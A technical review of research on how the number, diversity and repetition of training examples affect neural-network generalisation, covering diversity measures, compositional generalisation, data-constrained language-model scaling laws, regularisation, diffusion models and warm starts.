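For text and photographs, researchers usually calculate similarity from embeddings, lists of numbers that a network produces for each example and that are similar for similar examples. Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures of this type. They built sequences of five datasets with 10,000 items each, varied one of three components of diversity along each sequence, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Six measures, including the Vendi score, did this almost perfectly for all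 three components on artificial data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. There, the Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order (1 is a perfect match), against 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. No measure responded to one component alone, so a higher score does not show in which respect a dataset is more varied. Su and colleagues did not test whether a network learns more from the datasets with higher scores.

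### Training sets of equal size and unequal diversity

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) compared examples by their gradients because they suspected that embeddings capture the topic and wording of a text more than what a model learns from it. A gradient lists how a small change in each of a network's weights would change the loss on one example. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. If their gradients are unrelated, the network learns different things from them.

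To calculate their score, G-Vendi, the researchers use a small language model that needs no further training and has about half a billion weights. They calculate each example's gradient in this model and scale it to length 1. They then compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients, and calculate the Vendi score from those similarities.

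To test this view, Jung and colleagues had a large language model write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 training subsets from these two pools, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples in each maths subset and 10,000 or 50,000 in each inference subset. They fine-tuned a model on each subset and tested it on seven out-of-distribution benchmarks for its task. Because every subset for a task came from the same pool, the quality of the examples was about the same throughout.

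For subsets of the same size, G-Vendi accounted for about four-fifths of the differences in out-of-distribution performance (R² was 0.82 for maths and 0.79 for inference). The ordinary Vendi score, calculated from the embeddings of a much larger model, had R² values of 0.66 and 0.62. More data generally helped, but a diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000.

These correlations probably overstate how much diversity matters for ordinary subsets. Jung and colleagues found that random subsets of the same size had about the same diversity, so they built others with high or low diversity. They made the high-diversity subsets by sampling evenly from clusters of similar examples, and the low-diversity ones by starting with a few examples and repeatedly adding others that closely resembled them. A wide range of diversity makes a high R² easier to get, and few people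 would train on a set as repetitive as the least diverse of these.

A second experiment is more convincing because it compares two recipes that people might use. Jung and colleagues made one dataset from 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas, which are short descriptions of a person that the problem-writing model had to take into account. They made the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first varied the reasoning, and the second mostly varied the topic and wording. With 10,000 examples, the model trained on varied reasoning scored 54.8 out of distribution, relative to a model trained on the whole pool, and the one trained on varied personas scored 38.2. With 50,000 examples, the scores were 63.5 and 42.1. Training on 10,000 examples with varied reasoning therefore beat training on 50,000 with varied personas by more than 12 points. The embedding-based Vendi score was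 slightly higher for the persona sets, while G-Vendi ranked the two recipes in the same order as their test scores.

The number of examples mattered more on in-distribution tests. On held-out problems from the two collections that had supplied the seeds for the pool, a diverse set of 10,000 was less likely to beat a set of 50,000. Among subsets of 100,000, performance was worse when diversity, measured by G-Vendi, was below about 40, but above that level more diversity did not reliably help. These results are the most important limit on the view, because the usual experiment with a random subset of CIFAR-10 is also an in-distribution test.

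Jung and colleagues then used gradients to produce new data, in a method called Prismatic Synthesis. They group the existing examples into clusters by gradient, have a language model write new ones, and keep only those that fall into the sparsest clusters. When they generated maths problems without this filtering, performance levelled off at between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, but with it the model kept improving up to a million. For natural language inference, 515,000 generated examples gave an average out-of-distribution accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 66.2% for a mixture of three existing datasets with 943,000 examples. One of those three, with only 103,000 examples, gave 65.7% alone, so the other 840,000 added half a point. The datasets had different authors, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of diversity from that of quality. For the same reason, Jung and colleagues warn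 that G-Vendi cannot rank two datasets from unrelated sources.

### Unseen combinations

Coverage matters most when the test contains combinations that the training set lacks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied this with images that vary in two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has n possible values, which gives n² combinations. In training, each value appears with only k values of the other attribute, so the network sees n × k combinations and is tested on the other n × (n − k). Position, size and other details vary freely, which allows many different images of each combination. The network has to name both attributes. For example, after training on red circles and blue squares, it has to label a red square as "red" and "square".

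With three values per attribute, each paired in training with two values of the other attribute (n = 3, k = 2), a ResNet-50 trained from random weights classified almost every image of the six familiar combinations correctly. On the three unseen combinations, its accuracy dropped by 27–95%, depending on the dataset and the attribute. For handwritten digits in new colours, for example, it dropped by about 78%. Accuracy on one attribute in each dataset dropped much less, though, such as by only 3% for orientation in one set of shapes. The largest drops left accuracy far below the 33% expected from guessing among three values. The network had probably used one attribute as a clue to the other, which always gives the wrong answer for a combination absent from training.

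Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test set. This normally overstates a network's accuracy, so the real drops may be larger.

They then varied the number of images and the diversity separately. To test number, they fixed n = 3 and k = 1 and increased the training set from 7,500 images to 30,000, and in two datasets to as many as 120,000. Even with four times the data, accuracy on unseen combinations was 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But with k = 1, every red object might be a circle and every blue one a square, so the training images don't show which of the two attributes is the colour, and more images of the same three combinations wouldn't show it either. The experiment shows that number cannot make up for a complete lack of coverage, but it gives little evidence about cases where coverage is merely thin.

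To test diversity, one experiment increased the number of classes, n, while keeping the total number of images fixed and leaving out one combination per value (k = n − 1). Accuracy on unseen combinations improved, even though there were fewer images of each combination. Part of the gain may come from the share of possible combinations used in training, which rose from 67% at three classes to 90% at ten. Accuracy also rose in a further experiment that held the number of classes at its maximum and used more of the combinations for training.

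When the training set had fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the network did no better than chance on unseen ones. With 25–75%, it got 60–80% of them right. Above 75%, it exceeded 90% on most datasets, and its internal representation of an image was close to a sum of two parts, one for each attribute. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly such a sum, and the parts are independent enough, training on two combinations per attribute value is sufficient for perfect accuracy on the rest. In their experiments, however, the network developed this structure only after training on most of the combinations. Networks pretrained on varied data did better, though they too improved as the number of combinations rose.

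Collecting more images doesn't guarantee variety. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, lacks most pairs of adjectives and nouns, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat".

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found a similar effect in language. They define type diversity as the number of different rules that build phrases of one grammatical type. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same rule for noun phrases, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another, so swapping in new nouns does not raise the type diversity of noun phrases. They trained a small transformer on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. In the training set, noun phrases with a preposition appear only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test set, they appear as subjects, as in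 "The pizza in the oven burned".

Moisio and colleagues added new kinds of noun phrase to the training set one at a time. None was the kind that the test required. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Addition to the training set | Accuracy on the unseen structure |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
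| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4% |

The verb tenses served as a control because they make the sentences more varied without adding any kind of noun phrase. They raised accuracy by 4 points, which is well within the spread between runs. The additions also made the dataset 60% larger, so Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original training set by the same amount with new sentences of the old structures. Accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%.

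They repeated the test with 120 versions of SCAN, a simpler benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "look opposite left twice" into sequences of actions. All but one version had between 440,000 and 468,000 tokens. Accuracy on a held-out rule was around 0–3% when the training set had few rules of the same type, and rose to 60–90% when it had many. The same was true for both new words and new sentence structures, although earlier researchers had concluded that transformers are inherently worse at structures.

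Adding the wrong type of variety sometimes lowered accuracy. When Moisio and colleagues added 90 extra verbs to the training set, accuracy on a held-out verb was 93%, but it fell to 76% when they also added 90 new verb-phrase structures. With only 10 extra verbs, the same structures raised accuracy from 3% to 14%. At a fixed dataset size, each added rule leaves fewer examples of every other rule, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the test requires.

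### Why diverse data needs longer training

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, found a second drawback, which is longer training. They trained small transformers on artificial sentences that each combined a fact with a template. The fact was a pair of tokens, and the model had to learn that the second belongs with the first. The template supplied the filler tokens and set the positions of the fact's two tokens. Each of the 100 facts appeared in one to nine of the 10 templates. The researchers counted a model as generalising if it completed a fact correctly in a template where that fact had never appeared.

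This design isolates variety unusually well because only the pairings of facts and templates changed. At every level of diversity, the model saw each fact about equally often, and each template too. Facts that appeared in nine templates were repeated fewer times in each.

Every model eventually recalled all facts perfectly in the templates it had trained on, but models trained with more diversity took longer. In unfamiliar templates, the best level of diversity depended on the length of training. After about 3,000 updates, models with intermediate diversity were the most accurate. By 16,000 updates, the high-diversity models had caught up and overtaken the low-diversity ones. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates mostly failed in unfamiliar ones, even with further training, except when the facts stood in the same positions in every template, which gave the models a clue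 that didn't depend on variety.

Behnia and colleagues also tested why the low-diversity models failed. They froze everything in such a model except its last layer, which turns the internal representation into a prediction, and retrained that layer on diverse data. This barely helped, so the problem was in the representation. The high-diversity models learned slowly at first mainly because of the last layer. When they replaced it with a frozen copy from a well-trained model, facts that appeared in many templates took no longer to learn than facts that appeared in fewer.

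The models were tiny, with four layers, and most runs used only three different filler tokens, so the numbers of updates will not carry over to real language models. The pattern still matters when comparing training sets, because a diverse set can look worse than a repetitive one in a short run, and the ranking can reverse if both runs continue.

### Whether number and variety can be pulled apart

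One objection to this view is that random subsets lose number and variety together, so evidence from them supports either explanation. Jung and colleagues had difficulty finding random subsets with different diversity, which strengthens the objection. If all random subsets of one size are about equally varied, the number of examples will predict accuracy very well even if variety is the cause. Hoiem and colleagues' smooth curves therefore cannot show which matters more. The designs in this table can better separate the two, because each changes one quantity and holds the other roughly fixed.

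| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, subsets of one pool | Number and quality of examples | Diversity of gradients |
| Uselis and colleagues, first test | Combinations seen in training | Number of images |
| Uselis and colleagues, second test | Number of images | Classes and combinations |
| Moisio and colleagues, enlarged COGS | Sentence structures | Number of sentences |
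| Moisio and colleagues, SCAN | Number of tokens, approximately | Rules of each type |
| Behnia and colleagues | How often each fact and template appears | Pairings of facts and templates |

In all of these experiments, changing the variety of examples while keeping their number fixed had a large effect, and in the two that also varied the number alone, more examples hardly helped. But the clearest results came from testing networks on kinds of example that the experimenters had deliberately left out of training. A random subset of CIFAR-10 loses kinds by accident, mostly rare ones, and the test set contains few examples of each. The experiments therefore show that missing variety can greatly lower test accuracy, but they do not measure how much of the 22.7 points that Liu and Han's network lost was due to it. A more direct test on real images is to choose a subset for its diversity, which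 is a form of data pruning.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the number and variety of training rules independently. They trained transformers to work out a rule from up to 50 examples in the input, without any change to the weights. Each rule multiplied ten input numbers by ten hidden coefficients and added the results, so a rule can be treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They drew the training rules from a cap around one fixed direction, and a wider cap gave more varied rules.

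When the cap extended to about 120° from its centre, the transformers began to do equally well on rules from the whole space, including those pointing almost directly away from the cap's centre. With narrower caps, they did well only on rules like those in training. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap already contains about 94% of all directions, so the training rules had to be drawn from most of the space before the transformers did equally well on all of it.

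Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 rules, with caps of 15° to 180°. The models fell into three groups. Some memorised the training rules and failed on any others, some handled new rules inside the cap, and some also handled new rules outside it. On a grid of rule number against cap width, the boundaries between the groups ran diagonally, so the number of rules a model needed depended on how varied they were.

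## The view that training method decides how much scarce data costs

Some researchers argue that part of the reported drop in accuracy from scarce data comes from training with settings that suit a large dataset. Language models, for example, are usually trained with a single pass over the corpus (the collection of training text) and light regularisation, which works well when text is abundant. On a small corpus, a single pass leaves the network undertrained, while many passes with light regularisation make it overfit. Either way, the loss is higher than it needs to be. *Tune It or Don't Use It* used careful tuning to show the same problem with images.

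Experiments that train language models many times over a fixed corpus give stronger evidence, because the data stays the same while the number of epochs, network size, regularisation or prediction task changes. Mixing in other data does not count as a change of method, because it adds information. Learning-rate restarts matter mainly when training continues on new data.

### What each repetition adds

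Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with between 10 million and 9 billion weights, on subsets of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Some runs lasted 1,500 epochs. The researchers started from the Chinchilla formula, which treats every token as new, and replaced the number of tokens, D, with the effective data, D′, the number of new tokens that would help as much as the repeated ones.

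They assumed that each pass over the corpus is worth a fixed fraction, δ, less than the pass before. A corpus of U unique tokens is then worth U × [1 + (1−δ) + (1−δ)² + …], with one term for each epoch. They approximated this sum by

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one) and R\* is (1−δ)/δ. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave R\* = 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table applies this to a corpus of 100 million tokens. The data term is the part of the loss that limited data causes, which they estimated for C4 as 1,488/D′^0.3527.

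| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens, D′ | Data term | Data term if all tokens were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 400 million | 373 million | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 2 billion | 1.19 billion | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 billion | 0.84 | 0 |

Training on the 100 million tokens for four epochs helps nearly as much as training for one epoch on four times as much text. By the 20th epoch, another pass over the same tokens helps only as much as 30 million new ones. However long training continues, repeating the corpus never helps more than one epoch on 16.39 times as much text.

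The largest comparison fits the four-epoch row. A network with 8.7 billion weights trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than an identical network trained for one pass over 178 billion. The formula predicts that a single pass over the 44 billion tokens would raise the loss by only about 5%, so repetition gave roughly nine-tenths of the improvement that fresh text would have given.

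The gains were much larger on a small corpus. For 100 million tokens and one epoch, the Chinchilla formula gives a network of about 7 million weights. Muennighoff and colleagues got the best loss with roughly 20 to 60 times as many weights and 20 to 60 epochs. Their loss was less than half that of the recommended setup, but the run took about 7,000 times as much compute.

### Why more epochs eventually raise the loss

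The effective-data formula can describe diminishing returns but not harm, because D′ never falls as the number of epochs grows. In practice, if an autoregressive model (one that predicts each token from the tokens before it) keeps training on the same corpus, its loss on new text eventually rises. In every epoch, the model predicts the same next tokens from the same preceding text. At first, it lowers its training loss most easily by learning patterns that many passages share, such as grammar, which also help it predict new text. Once it has learned them, much of the remaining training loss comes from details that cannot be predicted from the earlier text, such as a particular name or number, but that a large model can memorise.

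Memorising a detail can make a model's predictions worse elsewhere. For example, a model that has memorised a passage in which "Leeds" follows "the meeting took place in" may give "Leeds" too much probability in other passages and the right city too little. If the right token's probability drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss on that token rises by 2.3. Test loss falls while the benefit of learning shared patterns outweighs this harm, and rises afterwards.

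*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with a corpus of 200 million tokens, training loss kept falling with more epochs while loss on held-out text began to rise. Accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks began to fall only after about twice as many epochs as it took for held-out loss to start rising.

Muennighoff and colleagues also saw the loss rise, but they removed most such runs before fitting their formula. They argued that nobody needs to predict the rise accurately, because one can avoid it by stopping training earlier or using a smaller network. The advice is reasonable, but because they removed those runs, their R\* describes repetition only where it did no visible harm.

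Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm as a separate term. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

where N is the number of weights, E is the floor, and A, B, α, β and P are fitted constants. The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repetitions and with the number of weights per unique token. Each extra epoch lowers the third term by less than the one before, but it adds the same amount to the penalty, so the loss must eventually turn upward. It turns sooner for a larger network or a smaller corpus. In their most detailed version, each repetition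 does more damage than the last.

The new formula fitted their own runs much better than the effective-data formula did. It also fitted the earlier data of Muennighoff and colleagues better, even with runs of up to 64 epochs included.

### The measured worth of a repeated token

Both formulas infer the value of repetition from a curve fitted to many runs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it more directly. For each network size, they trained several models for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text. They then trained the same network for several epochs on a fixed corpus and looked up how much fresh text, U_eq, would have given the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is

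η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

where D counts repeated tokens too. For example, if four epochs over 1 billion tokens match one epoch over 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens are worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.8.

They trained networks of 23 million to 361 million weights for up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. In later epochs, the value depended on the number of tokens processed per weight, D/N. With eight epochs, repeated tokens were worthless or harmful at 5 tokens per weight, but at 300 tokens per weight they were still worth about 0.65 times as much as fresh ones.

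Chai and Xiong also calculated that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs. This is about four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per weight and about ten at 300. The effective-data formula with R\* = 15.39 gives about 25 epochs, whatever the size of the network. The removal of runs with rising loss probably explains part of this difference. They also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare ended with a higher loss than one epoch over the same tokens, which the effective-data formula rules out.

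Their other results support the view that method matters, because they held the numbers of weights, unique tokens and epochs fixed and changed only how the repeats were arranged. Repeating each chunk of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (the loss in bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes). Concentrating the repeats on fewer passages also raised the loss. Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass helped, but only under heavy repetition.

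### Stronger regularisation

Weight decay is a standard regulariser that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Weights that encode common patterns recover because many examples push them back up, while weights used only to reproduce a few passages tend to keep shrinking. Language-model developers commonly set its strength to 0.1, which Kim and colleagues trace to the settings for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

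In one study, researchers trained networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens of filtered web text. With weight decay at the usual 0.1, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each size. The lowest loss was 3.75, and the largest network did worse than the one with 600 million weights. They then tuned weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time until no single change lowered the loss. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest network and 3.2, or 32 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss.

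They lowered it further by ensembling, which means training several networks with different random seeds and averaging their outputs. The networks learn somewhat different features from the same text, so the average uses more of what the corpus contains. The best settings for an ensemble were usually twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as for a single network, so each member overfitted more than a network tuned to work alone.

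| Method, on 200 million tokens | Best loss | Tokens the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 458 million |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The last two losses are extrapolated to infinitely large networks, and the last also to infinitely many of them. They imply data savings of 2.29 times and 5.17 times. Without extrapolation, the best single network saved 2.09 times and an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion weights each saved 3.75 times, so most of the gain does not depend on extrapolation. The standard method may have looked slightly worse than it should have because the largest network was unusually shallow for its width, which Kim and colleagues noticed only after most of the experiments had finished.

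An experiment with generated text supports this view particularly strongly. Kim and colleagues trained a network with 300 million weights on the corpus and used it to generate new text. They then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of the corpus and the generated text. The second network had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.71 for the first. The generated text contained no new information about language, because the network that wrote it had learned only from the corpus. The improvement therefore came from a better way of using the same 200 million tokens. The original corpus was still necessary, since training on the generated text alone gave a loss of 4.07.

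Weight decay also had a large effect in the experiments of Lovelace and colleagues, where raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty P by about 70%. In the simplest version of their formula, the best number of epochs is proportional to P^(−1/(1+β)). If β is about 0.3, as in the Chinchilla formulas, this cut multiplies the best number of epochs by about 2.5. A researcher who used weak weight decay would therefore have to stop training much earlier and would conclude that the corpus was less useful.

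### Larger networks or more epochs

Researchers disagree about how to use extra compute on a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues advised increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than the size of the network. Lovelace and colleagues found that training a larger network for fewer epochs works better beyond some compute budget. They tested this by training the networks that each group's formula recommended for the same amount of compute.

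| Unique tokens | Formula | Weights | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 3.23 |
| 250 million | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 3.17 |
| 250 million | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 3.13 |
| 500 million | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| 500 million | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| 500 million | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

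The losses here are the natural logarithms of the reported perplexities. The training runs in the rows for 500 million tokens used 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The Chinchilla recommendation had given a loss of 2.94 with half that compute, so following it with twice the compute made the model worse.

By contrast, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula puts the best network for 500 million tokens at only 164 million weights, trained for 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss within the range they tested, however it is divided between weights and epochs. They used one training recipe, whereas Kim and colleagues tuned the recipe for each network size and found that larger networks kept improving on a corpus less than half as big. A limit on the useful size of a network may therefore depend on the recipe as much as on the corpus.

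Researchers disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. When Chai and Xiong trained larger networks on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the corpus in proportion to the network, the best number barely changed.

### Diffusion models and autoregressive models

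Changing the prediction task can also delay overfitting. A masked diffusion language model learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. For each passage, the training algorithm picks a random probability between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The same sentence might appear as "The ___ sat on the ___" in one epoch and "___ cat ___ on the mat" in the next.

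An autoregressive model predicts each token from the same context in every epoch, so it can lower its training loss by memorising the answers. A diffusion model predicts randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones. A ten-token passage has 1,024 possible patterns of hidden and visible tokens, so the model rarely gets the same problem twice. Memorising the answer to one pattern helps less with the next, so the model has to learn how the words relate to each other. Random masking therefore works much like data augmentation for images.

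In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive models on 25, 50 and 100 million tokens of C4. They trained 100 models of each kind with nearly the same transformer design and the same settings. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, the most they plotted for that corpus, and showed no sign of overfitting.

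They also fitted the effective-data formula to both kinds of model. R\* was about 500 for diffusion and about 31 for autoregressive models. At these values, 100 epochs on a corpus are equivalent to one epoch on about 91 times as much unique data for a diffusion model and about 31 times as much for an autoregressive one. The autoregressive estimate is less reliable, because the formula cannot describe a rising loss and fitted those runs less well (R² was 0.76, against 0.98 for diffusion).

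To find out why diffusion models overfit later than autoregressive models, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained autoregressive models to predict the tokens of the same text in several random orders as well as the usual left-to-right order. Each increase in the number of orders lowered the held-out loss and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 epochs came close to that of diffusion models. Hiding some input tokens, or randomly switching off some of the connections between them, did not help. The benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of prediction problems rather than from noise alone.

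Diffusion models need more compute than autoregressive models. Earlier studies, which used each token once, had found that they needed up to 16 times as much to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute at which diffusion models catch up grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens, so doubling the corpus multiplies it by about 4.5. They trained a diffusion model with 2.3 billion weights on 500 million tokens, and it was still improving when they ran out of compute after 130 epochs. It beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks.

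The comparison had a weakness that the training-method view predicts, because both kinds of model used the standard weight decay of 0.1, which is far too weak for an autoregressive model on a small corpus. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens of filtered web text, with networks of 257 million weights.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
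|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay removed diffusion's advantage over autoregressive models. This does not show that autoregressive models are better, because a diffusion model's measured loss is only an upper bound on its true loss. However, Xu and colleagues reported the final loss for autoregressive models and the lowest loss at any epoch for diffusion models, which favours diffusion. They also found comparable losses at two other network sizes, and concluded that weak regularisation of the autoregressive models largely explained the earlier gap.

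They then asked whether masking would help a model already trained with strong weight decay. They trained an ordinary autoregressive model on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses. For a network of 1.4 billion weights, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The gain was only about 0.006 for the smallest network, which had 72 million weights and less capacity to memorise. Using a formula fitted to corpora of up to 400 million tokens, they estimated that masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The gain was modest but appeared in all five repeats at every network size, and again on a corpus that was mostly computer code.

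### Whether better training closes the gap

People who think the amount or variety of data matters most can accept all these results. They can reply that better training lowers the loss on a small corpus without making it equal to a large one. To test this reply, one has to compare repeated text with fresh text at the same compute. Chai and Xiong did so and found that repetition raised the loss by about

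0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = R·N/U

in bits per byte, with N here counting all the weights. For a network of 200 million weights and a corpus of 400 million tokens, the extra loss is 0.03 after four epochs and 0.18 after 16. With four times the corpus, 16 epochs cost only 0.04. A corpus that is small relative to the network therefore leaves a gap that more passes widen, at least with a fixed recipe.

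Replacing three-quarters of a network's training text with repeats of the rest barely lowered its test scores, but replacing 98% lowered them by about a third. Muennighoff and colleagues trained networks with 2.8 billion weights on 55 billion tokens each, counting repeats. They averaged the scores on 19 language tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is the maximum. The average was 20.9 with only fresh text, 20.6 with four epochs over 14 billion tokens, 19.2 with 14 epochs over 4 billion, and 14.1 with 44 epochs over 1.25 billion.

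These runs used standard regularisation, so a better method might have learned more from the same data. Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they repeated their experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. At every size, the standard method needed about twice as much text to match tuned weight decay, and about five times as much to match tuned weight decay with ensembles. In the fitted learning curves, a + b·n^(−c), better training lowered b but left the floor a (1.89 to 1.96) and the exponent c (0.23 to 0.24) almost unchanged, as Hestness and colleagues had claimed for better architectures.

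One can use these curves to estimate how much of the gap comes from the training method. With a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.235, the loss of the standard method falls from 3.75 on 200 million tokens to about 3.03 on 1.6 billion. With tuned weight decay and ensembles, it falls from 3.17 to about 2.68. Training on only an eighth of the text therefore raises the loss by about 0.72 with the standard method and 0.49 with the best one. By this estimate, poor training accounts for about a third of the reported gap, and two-thirds remain even with the best method. The best result on the small corpus (3.17) is still worse than the standard result on the large one (about 3.03).

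In one experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the ensemble also had smaller batches, repeated passes over the data and eight times as many weights, whereas the single model used settings from an earlier paper. A single model trained on 4 billion tokens with the better settings averaged only 35.8%. The experiment shows how much a good method can gain on scarce data, but measuring how much of the gap between the small and large corpora remains would require training on all 73 billion tokens with the same method.

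Scarce text also raises the loss of larger networks more, even with strong regularisation. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for weights and data, so it predicts the same gap in loss between two corpora for every network size. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between 100 million and 400 million tokens grew with network size. Their SoftQ formula, in which the number of weights and the amount of data interact, predicted the losses of runs left out of the fit better than the Chinchilla or effective-data formulas. Increasing network size, which was part of the better method in Kim and colleagues' experiments, therefore also makes additional text lower the loss more.

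Some training settings matter very little if training stops at the best moment. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned small language models to match search queries with relevant passages, using 5,000 to 320,000 labelled pairs. They trained each model until it overfitted and recorded the lowest loss it reached. For one model, changing the learning rate by a factor of 16 changed this loss by about 0.02 on average, while changing the number of pairs changed it by 0.66.

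That comparison favours the amount of data as the explanation, because it sets a 64-fold change in the number of examples against a single setting. The learning rate mostly determined how soon a model reached its lowest loss. Weight decay, which acts directly on overfitting, did lower the best loss when Fu and Zhan tuned it. Their models had also learned general language skills before fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to networks that start from random weights.

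## The view that starting on a small subset does lasting harm

People who hold this view argue that a network trained first on a small subset and then on the whole dataset will be less accurate on new images than an identical network trained on the whole dataset from the start, even if both train until they label almost every training image correctly. They also argue that ordinary further training won't repair the damage.

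The claim matters wherever data arrives gradually. A company that collects new images every day would like to continue training from yesterday's weights, which takes much less compute than starting again. If these warm starts lower accuracy, the company has to keep training from scratch to avoid the loss.

### Half the images, then all of them

This view comes mainly from an experiment in which Ash and Adams trained networks on half of the images and then on all of them. They trained each network on the half until it stopped improving, and they kept the learning rate at 0.001 throughout instead of lowering it on a schedule.

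Besides ResNet-18, they tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a simpler network with three layers, and logistic regression, which has one. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This table gives test accuracy with the Adam optimiser.

| Dataset | Model | Half only | Half, then all (warm) | All from the start (cold) | Gap between cold and warm |
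|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 31.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 6.4 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP | 36.0% | 36.1% | 39.4% | 3.3 |
| SVHN | MLP | 67.5% | 69.4% | 76.7% | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logistic regression | 9.3% | 9.9% | 10.2% | 0.3 |

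On CIFAR-100, the ResNet gained 9.9 points from the second half of the images when it had them from the start, but only 3.5 when they were added later. The MLP on CIFAR-10 gained almost nothing when the second half was added later. The ResNet showed no real gap on SVHN, where it had only 1.3 points left to gain after the first half. The harm can still occur on an easy dataset, since the MLP lost 7.3 points on SVHN. It also occurs without Adam: with plain gradient descent, the ResNet on CIFAR-10 scored 51.7% from a warm start and 56.2% from a cold one.

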